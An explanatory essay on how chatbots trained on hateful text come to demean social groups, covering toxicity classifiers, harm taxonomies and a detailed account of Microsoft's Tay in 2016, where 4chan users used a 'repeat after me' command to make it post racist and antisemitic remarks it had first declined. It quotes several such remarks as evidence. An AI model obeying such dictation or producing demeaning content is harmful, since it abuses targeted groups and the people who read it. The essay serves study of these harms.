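# How chatbots trained on hateful text come to demean social groups

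## What it means for a chatbot to demean a social group

A chatbot demeans a social group when it insults or belittles people of a particular race, religion, gender, sexuality or disability. Most current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of human writing. Some of that writing is hateful, and a chatbot can learn to demean groups from it. Researchers class this as a representational harm, which a system does by how it portrays a group, as distinct from an allocative harm, which withholds something such as a loan or a job from the group's members.

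In *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, a guide for people who build AI systems, Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) give a typical hypothetical case of a public chatbot whose training data contain hate speech or other offensive language. Such a chatbot can use offensive language even when nobody prompts it to. They warn that, without proper context, its replies can cause offence or psychological harm, or incite hatred or violence. Offence and psychological harm affect the person reading, but a reader outside the group can also be incited to harm someone else.

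The case is hypothetical. For the claim about unprompted language, the Playbook relies on an experiment by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They gave five language models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, only a start marker, and each model produced 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A toxicity classifier, which estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, scored each passage from 0 to 1. For every model, the expected highest score in a batch of 100 passages was above 0.5. For most of the models, the expected highest score in a batch of 1,000 was above 0.9.

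This is good evidence that the models could produce toxic text without encouragement from a user. It is weaker evidence about the Playbook's chatbot, because the five models were raw text predictors not yet trained to hold a conversation, and the classifier measured toxicity, which is not the same as demeaning a group.

### Offensive, toxic, hateful, demeaning

Smith and colleagues describe demeaning as output that serves to "demean, marginalize, or oppress certain groups of people", and add that it can include hate speech or offensive language. The description is partly circular, and the addition combines several things that are worth distinguishing. Since 2024, researchers have proposed tighter definitions that start from what a speaker does in saying something. The examples below are invented and use left-handed people in place of groups that face real abuse.

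| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Coarse wording, such as swearing, whatever its subject | "Damn, the bloody printer has jammed again." |
| Toxicity | Rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion | "You obviously haven't read the article, so do us all a favour and stop commenting." |
| Hate speech | Speech attacking people for belonging to a social group | "With regret, I ask every shop to turn away left-handed customers. They are cleverer than we are and will soon own the town." |
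| Demeaning | Casting a social group as lower in status or less deserving of respect | "Left-handed people are delightful company, though naturally one wouldn't put them in charge of anything." |

The sentence about the printer contains two swear words but demeans nobody, while the last sentence ranks a whole group below everyone else in polite, even affectionate, language.

The shop sentence is the most debatable of the four. It is courteous and credits left-handed people with superior ability, but it urges others to harm them for being left-handed. A critic could fairly argue that turning customers away already treats them as less deserving of respect. The sentence might also make left-handed readers leave the discussion, which would make it toxic. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes toxicity as a broader category that includes hate speech. In practice,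 most hate speech is also rude and demeaning.

Whether the polite sentence about left-handed people is also hate speech depends on the definition used, and Smith and colleagues caution that there is no consensus on one. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (2021), which describes a hate-speech detection task, uses a definition that covers ascribing deficiencies to people because they are members of a group, as the sentence does. *Hate Speech Detection* (2018) uses a narrower definition that requires a clear intention to incite harm or promote hatred, and the sentence probably doesn't meet it. Tests of intention are also awkward to apply to a chatbot, since there may be no person who meant the sentence.

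The meaning of "offensive" also varies. The HASOC task uses the word for insults to an individual and labels plain swearing separately as "profane". The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) uses "offensive language" as an umbrella term that includes hate speech.

It seems clear that a list of bad words will not separate these categories. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected about 24,800 tweets, each containing a term from a list that internet users had compiled as hate speech. At least three people labelled each tweet. Majorities judged 5% of the tweets to be hate speech and 76% to be merely offensive. The labellers' own attitudes affected the result, as they tended to call racist and homophobic terms hateful and sexist ones only offensive.

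### Where hateful text can enter

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and hateful text can get in at five points.

The first is **pretraining**. Developers assemble a very large corpus, much of it from the web. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did come next becomes more probable. In symbols, it minimises

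−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. Nothing in that sum distinguishes a hateful post from a recipe. Each makes text of its own kind a little more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given one question it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

**Post-training** turns the base model into a chatbot. People write example answers, or people and automated systems compare several answers to the same request. Further training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the examples or the preferred ones. Developers use this stage to suppress hateful replies, but it can also introduce them, since example conversations from real users or forums may contain them and a rater may reward a demeaning joke for being funny.

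Late training can change a model's behavior substantially. After Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic web documents, the chance that it would produce at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted attempts rose from 33% to 93%. This was extra pretraining, without example answers or preferences, so it only suggests what hateful material in post-training might do.

Once the chatbot is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed, and everything else that shapes its replies reaches it as text. The operator, the company or person running the service, supplies a **system prompt**, which gives the chatbot instructions before each conversation. These might tell it to play a bigot, or merely to disregard politeness. The software may add **retrieved or live posts**, such as search results or the social-media thread where a user asked a question, so a hateful post can affect replies within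 hours. Finally, **the user** can ask for an insult, paste one in, or set a hostile tone that the model then continues.

The model predicts its reply from all of this text. Gehman and colleagues measured how much the opening words matter by having GPT-2 continue half-sentences 25 times each. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was 48% when the half-sentence was non-toxic and 88% when it was toxic.

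The entry points differ in how far the damage spreads and how easily someone can undo it. What a model learns in pretraining or post-training is stored in its parameters, so it is present in every conversation and usually takes more training to correct. A system prompt also reaches every conversation on that operator's service, but the operator can quickly delete a bad line. A user's words ordinarily affect only that user's conversation, unless the company later trains on it.

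Readers cannot tell from a demeaning reply alone how hateful text influenced it. The polite sentence about left-handed people could come from a base model trained heavily on hateful forums or from a well-behaved chatbot given a bad system prompt. People can therefore agree that a reply was demeaning but disagree about what caused it.

### What a toxicity score means

Nobody can read millions of passages, so researchers use toxicity classifiers. The best known is Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw will run it until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

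Jigsaw trained Perspective on human judgements. According to documentation that the software project ModsysML reproduces, between three and ten paid raters looked at each comment and marked whether it was toxic. The comment's label was the share who said yes, so six raters out of ten gave a label of 0.6. The version that Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe learned from 38 million labelled records. For each text the classifier produces a number p between 0 and 1, and training penalises its distance from the label y through the quantity

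−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p equals y.

On this account, a score of 0.5 means that about half of readers would call the text toxic, not that the text is half as bad as a text can be. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a cruel remark that readers disagree about.

Even that reading is too generous, because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and few real collections have that proportion. Suppose 5% of the comments on a forum are toxic, and that the toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset. A comment that scores 0.5 looks equally typical of both kinds, so its chance of being toxic is still 5%. A score of 0.9 raises the chance only to about 32%.

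Gehman and colleagues read the toxicity score as a probability because it was calibrated, and counted anything from 0.5 upwards as toxic. But Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, hold that the score has no absolute meaning, and report that cut-offs generally lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Jigsaw's documentation gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the range in which the classifier is uncertain. It seems safest to treat 0.5 as a convention that is useful for comparing two models on the same version of the classifier, but poor for estimating how many people a passage would upset.

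The score can also change for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Nogara and colleagues ran German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines through Perspective and got a median score of 0.132, but machine translations of the same tweets into English had a median of 0.012. In an older test, described in AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, a sentence agreeing with the previous comment scored 32% when it began "As a Black woman" and 3% when it began "As a French man". Jigsaw's documentation attributes errors of this kind to the training data, in which comments about frequently targeted groups are too often abusive, so the classifier learned to associate the groups' names with abuse.

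Failing to flag hateful text is the more important error for this subject. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. All five let through too much implicit hate speech, which uses stereotypes, irony or coded wording and contains no slurs. The polite sentence about left-handed people is an example. A low toxicity score is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot does not demean anyone.

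Some newer classifiers, such as Llama Guard, take a written policy along with the text, so a tester could in principle test for demeaning content directly. The result then depends on the quality of the policy.

### Why public release matters

Smith and colleagues limit their case to public chatbots. A researcher who sees a hateful passage in a laboratory expects such output and knows its source. But the users of a public chatbot include members of the groups it demeans, who may have come for something unrelated, such as help with a tax form.

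Those users may also judge a reply differently from the average rater. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. An average score across all raters can therefore understate how toxic a comment seems to the people most often attacked.

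A person with a low opinion of left-handed people can share it with only so many others, whereas one chatbot may answer millions of people, using the same parameters for every reply. If a chatbot gives ten million replies a day and one in 100,000 demeans a group, it gives about 100 demeaning replies a day, most of them in private conversations where no moderator or bystander will object. A tester who reads 1,000 replies before release has a 99% chance of seeing no demeaning ones.

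## Tay and the first explanations, 2016 to 2018

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. By the time it went offline shortly after midnight, about 16 hours later, it had posted more than 93,000 tweets, some of which insulted or threatened Black people, Jews, Mexicans, feminists and transgender people. Tay became the standard example of a chatbot that demeans social groups, but it is unclear from the public record how much of the abuse Tay composed and how much users dictated to it.

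### How Microsoft built it

Microsoft based Tay on XiaoIce, its chatbot for Chinese social networks, which had 20 million registered users. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that both programs could store conversations, search them for similar situations, and rank the possible answers. A modern language model instead composes its reply token by token. Accounts published at the time do not make clear how far Tay also composed its own sentences.

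Tay's material came from public data, improvisational comedians and its users. On its website, quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), Microsoft said it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" the "relevant public data". *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes Tay's main database as a corpus that kept growing as it took in what people typed to it.

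Tay seems to have had filters, although some reports said it had none. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News for *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* that it had some filters for vulgarity. It also had prepared replies on a few sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police put in a chokehold in 2014.

### What users dictated and what Tay composed

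Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) cites some of Tay's worst tweets, including a call to put Black people in concentration camps, support for a genocide of Mexicans, a claim that the Holocaust was made up, and a sexual insult to the game developer Zoë Quinn. It is hard to tell who wrote these tweets.

If a user typed the command "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever the user typed next. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan whose members enjoy provoking strangers, started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day. They baited it more or less at random for nearly six hours. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered the command by accident, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan.

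In one exchange in the BuzzFeed News report, a user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay answered that it did not comment on such issues. When the user then gave the command, Tay posted the remark.

Davi Ottenheimer, whom Thomas credits with uncovering the trick, analysed tens of thousands of tweets and reports in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that users had dictated almost all of the objectionable ones. Users would then photograph only the last line of the exchange, so that Tay appeared to have spoken unprompted. Ottenheimer posted a small sample that he described as not random, so his count is difficult to check.

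The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and agreed that many of the nastiest were copies, but it found others that nobody seemed to have dictated. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours, Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also said it loved feminism. It called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, "stunning" in one tweet and denied that she was a real woman in another. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), in MIT Technology Review, reports that when the magazine's reporter doubted that Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry, Tay replied with a tweet accusing the singer Taylor Swift of rape.

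Even these replies do not show where Tay got its material. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) treats the Gervais sentence as proof that Tay had learned language from the trolls and was repeating it unprompted. Thomas also believed at first that Tay stored dictated phrases and reused them in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. He thinks the Gervais sentence was a fairly ordinary error by a program that drew on a large corpus, linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, and put them in the wrong place.

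The sentence is evidence about Tay's users if IEEE Spectrum is right, and about the data Microsoft started with if Thomas is right. Thomas's search counts against the idea that Tay reused dictated text, but Tay could still have picked up phrases from the many ordinary hostile tweets it was receiving.

### Who was to blame

Microsoft's statements changed in emphasis. In one, which The Verge printed, the company attributed some inappropriate responses to Tay's learning and called them "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". In another, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Neff and Nagy quote his central claim that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee added that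 the team had done a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the program, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility.

Lee blamed the attackers for what Tay posted, and Microsoft for leaving one vulnerability open. The 4chan threads support his claim that the attack was coordinated. But Lee did not say that the vulnerability was the repeat command, and Thomas thinks this omission matters. Thomas, who says he had no access to the code, guesses that a developer wrote the command for testing and nobody removed it. If so, the failure was a lapse in ordinary quality control, and exploiting it did not require a sophisticated attack.

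Eric Horvitz, who managed Microsoft's research and artificial intelligence work, gave a less flattering account in Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018), saying "we didn't plan for how it was going to perform in the open world". He had asked senior language researchers to find out what went wrong. According to Fortune, they quickly determined that the team had overlooked the basic practices of blocking offensive words, as simpler chatbots usually did, and limiting what kind of data Tay would absorb.

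This is hard, though perhaps not impossible, to reconcile with Lee's claim of "a lot of filtering". Microsoft may have filtered the starting data and written rules for a few topics but put almost no safeguards on new material from users. In that case Microsoft is mostly responsible, since a company that invites the public to teach its chatbot can expect some people to teach it abuse.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that better precautions of the usual kind would not have been enough. They discuss "learning software", which is any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays as it was when developers tested it against a specification. Learning software keeps changing after release, so the earlier tests soon no longer apply to the program in use. If it uses a neural network, probably nobody on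 the team can trace a bad output to its cause and repair it. Developers therefore cannot be confident of how it will behave, and should expect it to misbehave in ways they have not thought of. The three had warned in 2008 that not knowing what a program will do does not excuse the people who release it.

They conclude that such developers owe the public extra care: a controlled environment for initial learning, outside review like that for experiments on people, openness about what developers do not know, and more testing. They also think people should have monitored Tay throughout its first day, which would have kept every offensive tweet from the public.

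Microsoft could have afforded to have people check every tweet before it appeared. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, so about 17 people working at a time could have done it if each tweet took ten seconds. The checks would, however, have spoiled the quick banter Microsoft wanted.

The broader argument depends on how much of Tay's abuse users dictated, which the record leaves open. If Ottenheimer is right that they dictated nearly all of it, Tay's learning had little to do with the abuse. A program that never learned anything would also have posted slurs on command, and ALICE, an older open-source chatbot library, had a similar command. Miller and colleagues might still be right about learning software in general, but Tay would be a poor example.

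XiaoIce also gave Microsoft some grounds for confidence, since it had already held billions of conversations without a comparable scandal. Neff and Nagy emphasize that functionally similar code was sociable on Chinese networks but became abusive on Twitter within hours.

Many people took this kind of contrast to mean that Tay had simply mirrored its surroundings. Loukides (2016), in *Learning from Tay*, wrote that artificial intelligence will reflect our prejudices "whether our prejudices are overt or hidden". Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two main reactions. One reflected the same idea, casting Tay as a victim of human ugliness, while the other cast it as a threat, with many references to science fiction. If Tay only mirrored its surroundings, the blame falls on Twitter's users or society at large, and therefore on nobody in particular.

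The comparison to a mirror is weak in one respect, because Tay's users chose what to show it, and some of them were trying to make it offensive. Microsoft also chose to put Tay on Twitter. Caroline Sinders, a designer whom Neff and Nagy quote, replied that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw", and that Twitter's history of harassment made the outcome foreseeable. She seems right to me about responsibility, even if hostile users were the immediate cause.

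### The word blacklist

As a remedy, most commentators proposed a blacklist, a list of words that a chatbot may not use. Schlesinger and colleagues report that people who built Twitter bots were incredulous that Microsoft had apparently released Tay without one.

Before posting, the program searches its draft for every string of letters on the list and discards the draft if it finds one, even inside a longer word. Schlesinger and colleagues examine a public list called wordfilter, written by Darius Kazemi. It includes short stems to catch variants of a slur, and one of them is also the beginning of "Pakistan". Kazemi knew this and accepted blocking a few innocent words to miss fewer slurs.

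That trade-off may be sensible for a bot that posts jokes, but it prevents a chatbot meant to talk with anyone about anything from naming Pakistan, even to a user from there. Schlesinger and colleagues object that this makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible, a harm researchers now call erasure. A list also cannot distinguish an attacker's use of a slur from its use by members of the group who have reclaimed it.

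Word lists also fail in the opposite way, by missing demeaning text that contains no listed word, and this failure is as serious. A list would have stopped the slurs that users dictated to Tay. It would also have stopped the Gervais sentence if it included "Hitler", as chatbot word lists apparently often did then. But no plausible list contains the words Tay used to call feminism a cult or to deny that Jenner was a woman.

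The Holocaust tweet is an even harder case. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) recounts that a user asked whether the Holocaust happened and Tay answered that "it was made up". The answer is objectionable only when read with the question. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar proposed filtering on words such as "Holocaust" and giving a stock reply like "I don't know anything about that". That would have prevented the denial, but Tay would also have professed ignorance to anyone who asked in good faith.

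Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019, was much more cautious. IEEE Spectrum reports that it shut down conversations about politics and religion, and left if the user persisted, with a line such as "im better than u bye". A topic-based rule treats a user who mentions her religion in passing much like one who attacks it. Fortune reports that Zo still called the Koran "very violent", and that Microsoft's staff had to adjust it repeatedly.

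Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, tried Zo in September 2017. They had been discussing A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian hip-hop group with Cayuga and Ojibway members, and asked Zo, with a typo, what it thought. Zo replied "Choctaw", the name of a different Indigenous people, originally from what is now the southeastern United States. The researchers suggest that the program had associated the conversation with Indigenous nations and retrieved the name of one. They call the reply racist because it treats thousands of distinct nations as interchangeable.

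This is a single garbled exchange, and their account of the mechanism is a guess. "Choctaw" is also closer to erasure than to an insult. But the exchange illustrates their point about lists well, because the offending word is a people's own name, and blocking it would repeat the mistake with "Pakistan".

Their preferred remedy was to train a chatbot on large collections of respectful and varied conversation about race before releasing it to users. Developers later also tried using word lists to remove text from training corpora.

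Tay is little help in judging either idea, because Microsoft described its starting data only as "public data" and its database began to change with its first conversations. In Exploring Possibility Space, Thomas quotes another developer whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after launch, and who could trace the change through the logs to one vitriolic user. With similar logs for Tay, researchers might be able to establish what its users taught it, but not what hateful text does in a corpus that stays fixed after release. To examine the training text separately from the conversation, they needed models that did not learn from their users.

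## How the harm was named and classified, 2017 to 2022

Most of the argument over Tay was about blame. Researchers had no settled name for the harm a chatbot does to a group by insulting it, and those who studied unfair software mostly studied programs that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In 2017, "The Problem With Bias", a conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, distinguished allocative harm, which covers unfair decisions of this kind, from representational harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) explains that representational harm includes showing some groups in a worse light than others, demeaning them, and failing to recognise that they exist.

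Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, brought the distinction to a larger audience the same year in "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote at the machine-learning conference NIPS. Gizmodo reported her saying that "bias" already had a precise meaning in machine learning, usually an error in estimation or a sample that over- or under-represents part of a population. A model that reproduced a hateful corpus perfectly would not be biased in that sense.

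According to Packt Hub's summary of the lecture, an allocative harm happens at a definite moment and is easy to count, while a representational harm gradually affects attitudes and beliefs and is harder to formalise or track. The summary also describes representational harm as the root of all allocative harm. That is probably too strong, since a bank's program can reject applicants because it has too little data about them, even if nobody thinks less of them.

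### Why existing fairness measures missed it

A typical fairness measure compares decisions. Demographic parity, one of the simplest, requires that

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b),

where D = 1 means that a person gets the loan and G is the person's group. If a bank approves 60% of right-handed applicants and 40% of left-handed ones, the gap is 20 percentage points.

A chatbot that calls left-handed people stupid has not approved or refused anything, so there is no decision D to compare. An auditor could instead define D as whether a user gets a correct answer. But if the chatbot answers everyone correctly and adds the same insult each time, it treats left- and right-handed users identically and the gap is zero. The measure misses this harm because it compares how a system treats its users, while the harm comes from how the system describes a group, many of whose members may never use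 it.

Many researchers wrote as if a demeaning remark mattered only when it eventually led to someone losing a job or a home, in which case measuring allocative harm would be enough. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on "bias" in language software and found that 16% mentioned an immediate representational harm, such as stereotyping, alongside a more distant allocative one, often an unfair résumé filter. Many of these papers justified their work by the distant harm, even when they did not measure it. Of all 146 papers, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

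Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms are "harmful in their own right", because language helps to keep social hierarchies in place. Names for groups, for example, convey rank as well as membership, which is one reason people campaign against calling immigrants "illegal". It is less clear that better wording raises a group's standing, and Blodgett and colleagues describe that effect of gender-fair language as a hope. But their main claim does not depend on it, since a customer insulted by a shopkeeper has reason to complain even if charged the usual price.

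### The taxonomies

In 2020, demeaning speech did not yet have its own category. Blodgett and colleagues' survey that year divided representational harms into stereotyping and everything else. The second category combined language that denigrates a group, software that works worse for some groups, and text that misrepresents how common some groups are. The team explains that most papers outside stereotyping were too unclear to sort further. Few of the surveyed papers dealt with chatbots. Of the 146, 17 covered language modelling or dialogue, while 54 covered embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a program.

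In her doctoral thesis, *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett (2021) divided representational harm into six types: alienation, quality of service, stereotyping, denigration and stigmatisation, erasure, and public participation. She compared the split between allocative and representational harm to the philosopher Nancy Fraser's distinction between unjust distribution and the failure to recognise or represent people properly.

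Blodgett's definition of denigration builds on Crawford's, in which a system denigrates people when it applies a label with a long history of demeaning them, such as a slur. She extends this to outputs that have dehumanising or offensive associations, or that otherwise threaten people's sense of security or dignity. Stigmatisation concerns ways of speaking, as when toxicity classifiers rate African American English as more toxic than mainstream American English.

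Blodgett's examples show how hard it is to separate stereotyping from denigration. In response to text about Muslims and a mosque, GPT-3 wrote about a man blowing himself up to reach paradise. After a mention of a Black woman, it described her hair as a mess and her clothes as unkempt. Blodgett discusses both examples under stereotyping, although they also seem to fit her definition of denigration.

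Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, built on the thesis and tried to sharpen the boundaries. They used five categories: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and quality of service. Disparagement is any behaviour that reinforces the idea that some groups are less valuable than others and less deserving of respect or resources. They preferred the word to "denigration", which evokes blackening a reputation and can have racial connotations in the United States. Dehumanisation denies a group's shared humanity, for instance by likening its members to something non-human. In their view, it always contributes to disparagement, but a model can disparage a group without dehumanising it.

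They also suggest distinguishing disparagement from stereotyping by swapping in another group's name. A sentence calling some group the worst kind of people works equally well with any group's name, but a stereotype usually makes no sense after the swap because it has to be well known in a particular culture. This test works for generic abuse but not for slurs. A slur fails the swap because it targets one group, even though it need not attribute any particular characteristic to the group's members.

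While these researchers were dividing up representational harm, a team at the AI company DeepMind was trying to list everything that might go wrong with a language model. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, describe 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
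- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction
- harms from automation, unequal access and environmental costs

The area of discrimination, exclusion and toxicity has four entries: social stereotypes and unfair discrimination, exclusionary norms, toxic language, and lower performance for some languages and groups. Demeaning speech appears in two of them. The stereotypes entry counts demeaning a group as a representational harm, while the toxic language entry lists "demeaning language" with profanity, threats and identity attacks.

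Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) revised their scheme in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*. They call the area "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and replace "toxic language" with "hate speech and offensive language". They mention demeaning language only under stereotypes but keep insults and identity attacks under hate speech, so a hateful remark about a group still falls under both.

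Both versions also describe a mechanism in which a model trained to imitate its corpus imitates the hatred in it too. The 2021 version adds that a model can exaggerate small biases in its data as well as copy them. As evidence that models reproduce stereotypes, it cites a test in which GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" to "money" in 5%. The training text is the most likely source of such associations, but the test cannot establish that because it used one finished model and did not vary the training text.

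The mechanism is also a poor fit for the tweets that users dictated to Tay, although the 2021 version mentions Tay as an example of toxic language. The tweets might have belonged under malicious uses, but the entries in that area cover disinformation, fraud, harmful code, and surveillance and censorship, not users who get a chatbot to abuse a group.

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, studied image tagging, in which software attaches words to pictures, but most of their scheme also applies to text. They describe four types of harm: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing, and reifying, which means treating the boundaries of social groups as natural and fixed. A system demeans a group when it suggests that the group's members are less worthy of respect than other people. It can do so with a slur, or with a word that is harmless elsewhere,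 as when Google Photos tagged Black people as gorillas. It can also belittle something central to a group's identity, for example by tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume", or call the group's members "beautiful" less often than other people, which an auditor would notice only across many pictures.

Removing tags that cause trouble can lead to another harm, erasure. If a developer deletes the name of a religious object because the software might misapply it, the software can no longer recognise the object. The word lists that stopped Twitter bots from naming Pakistan had the same defect.

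*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) used a prepublication version of Katzman's scheme that included a fifth type of harm, denying people the opportunity to identify themselves. Katzman and colleagues later reclassified this as a harm to individuals, reasoning that representational harm concerns the standing of a group.

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, tried to combine these vocabularies. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, finishing in July 2022, and sorted the harms into five families: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal. Their six types of representational harm follow an early version of Katzman's scheme. One is "demeaning social groups", which they define in Wang's words as casting groups as "lower status and less deserving of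 respect". They connect it with language that marginalises or oppresses a group, and Smith and colleagues' Playbook has a similar description. Their examples include hateful model predictions about Muslims and online ads that mentioned arrests more often beside names associated with Black people.

They classify online harassment, however, as an interpersonal harm, under "technology-facilitated violence", and emotional distress as another, under "diminished health and well-being". The distinction seems to depend on whether a person uses software to abuse someone, which is interpersonal harm, or the software produces a demeaning output by itself, which is representational harm. A chatbot that a user has goaded into abuse, as users goaded Tay, falls between the two.

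### One reply in every taxonomy

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which scissors to buy for an office. It recommends a pair and adds, "Left-handed people are clumsy cattle, and nobody should have to take orders from them." The remark contains a stereotype ("clumsy"), a dehumanising comparison ("cattle") and a claim about rank ("nobody should have to take orders from them"). The table shows where the remark fits best in each scheme.

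| Taxonomy | Heading for the remark | Who suffers the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach, 2017 | Representational harm | The group |
| Blodgett and colleagues, 2020 | Stereotyping; other representational harms | The group |
| Blodgett, 2021 | Stereotyping; denigration | The group, including its members' sense of security and dignity |
| Dev and colleagues, 2021 | Stereotyping; disparagement; dehumanisation | The group, and members who meet the remark |
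| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination; toxic language | The group; readers, and anyone they are incited to attack |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination; hate speech and offensive language | The group; readers, and anyone they are incited to attack |
| Katzman and colleagues, 2023 | Stereotyping; demeaning | The group |
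| Shelby and colleagues, 2023 | Stereotyping; demeaning; diminished health and well-being, if the remark distresses someone | The group; the distressed person |

None of the schemes classes the remark as an allocative harm until somebody acts on it, for example by passing over a left-handed colleague for promotion. Every scheme with a category for stereotyping would put "clumsy" there. They differ over "cattle", since Dev and colleagues give dehumanisation its own category, while Blodgett's thesis and Katzman's scheme treat it as a way of denigrating or demeaning. That difference is mostly about how finely to sort harms, but the disagreement over hate speech is more fundamental.

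### Harm to the reader or to the group

Weidinger's entries on toxic language and hate speech describe how reading such text can offend people, harm them psychologically, or incite hatred or violence. Because the harm comes from exposure, the same entry can include plain swearing, which demeans no group.

Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms affect a group's standing, and therefore all its members, including those who never see the output. They do not treat these as harms to specific individuals. Wang and colleagues make a similar choice about what to measure. Although a caption might harm either the people in a picture or the people who read the caption, Wang and colleagues consider only the people in the picture.

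A right-handed manager who already looks down on left-handed people may enjoy the remark about scissors. He suffers no offence or distress, so the remark does harm under an account based on exposure only if it incites him to do something, whereas under an account based on standing it does harm straight away by reinforcing his contempt. If a left-handed woman reads the same remark, is upset and tells nobody, her distress is an obvious harm from exposure, but it is hard to see how the remark has changed the group's standing, unless producing it was enough to do so.

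How the harm is classified affects which remedies make sense. A warning or an opt-in setting for crude replies can protect readers from an unpleasant surprise, but it does little for left-handed people if the users who opt in enjoy insults about them. Weidinger and colleagues consider adjusting toxicity classification to the user's identity, since groups differ in what they find unacceptable, but warn that this could raise stereotyping and privacy problems. There is a more basic objection if the harm is to a group's standing, because a chatbot that expressed contempt for left-handed people only to right-handed users would upset fewer readers but might do the group more damage.

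It also affects measurement. Toxicity scores reflect readers' judgements, which suits an account of harm based on exposure. Dev and colleagues define disparagement by a group's value and the respect it deserves, yet they name toxicity ratings and hate-speech scores as the usual measures of it.

It seems best to keep both accounts, because each covers a harm that the other misses, but the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers can ask readers whether a reply upset them, but the claim about a group's standing relies on work by linguists and social psychologists on how language transmits stereotypes. The taxonomies offer little direct evidence of how much a chatbot's remarks change anyone's opinion of a group.

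### Behaviour and consequences

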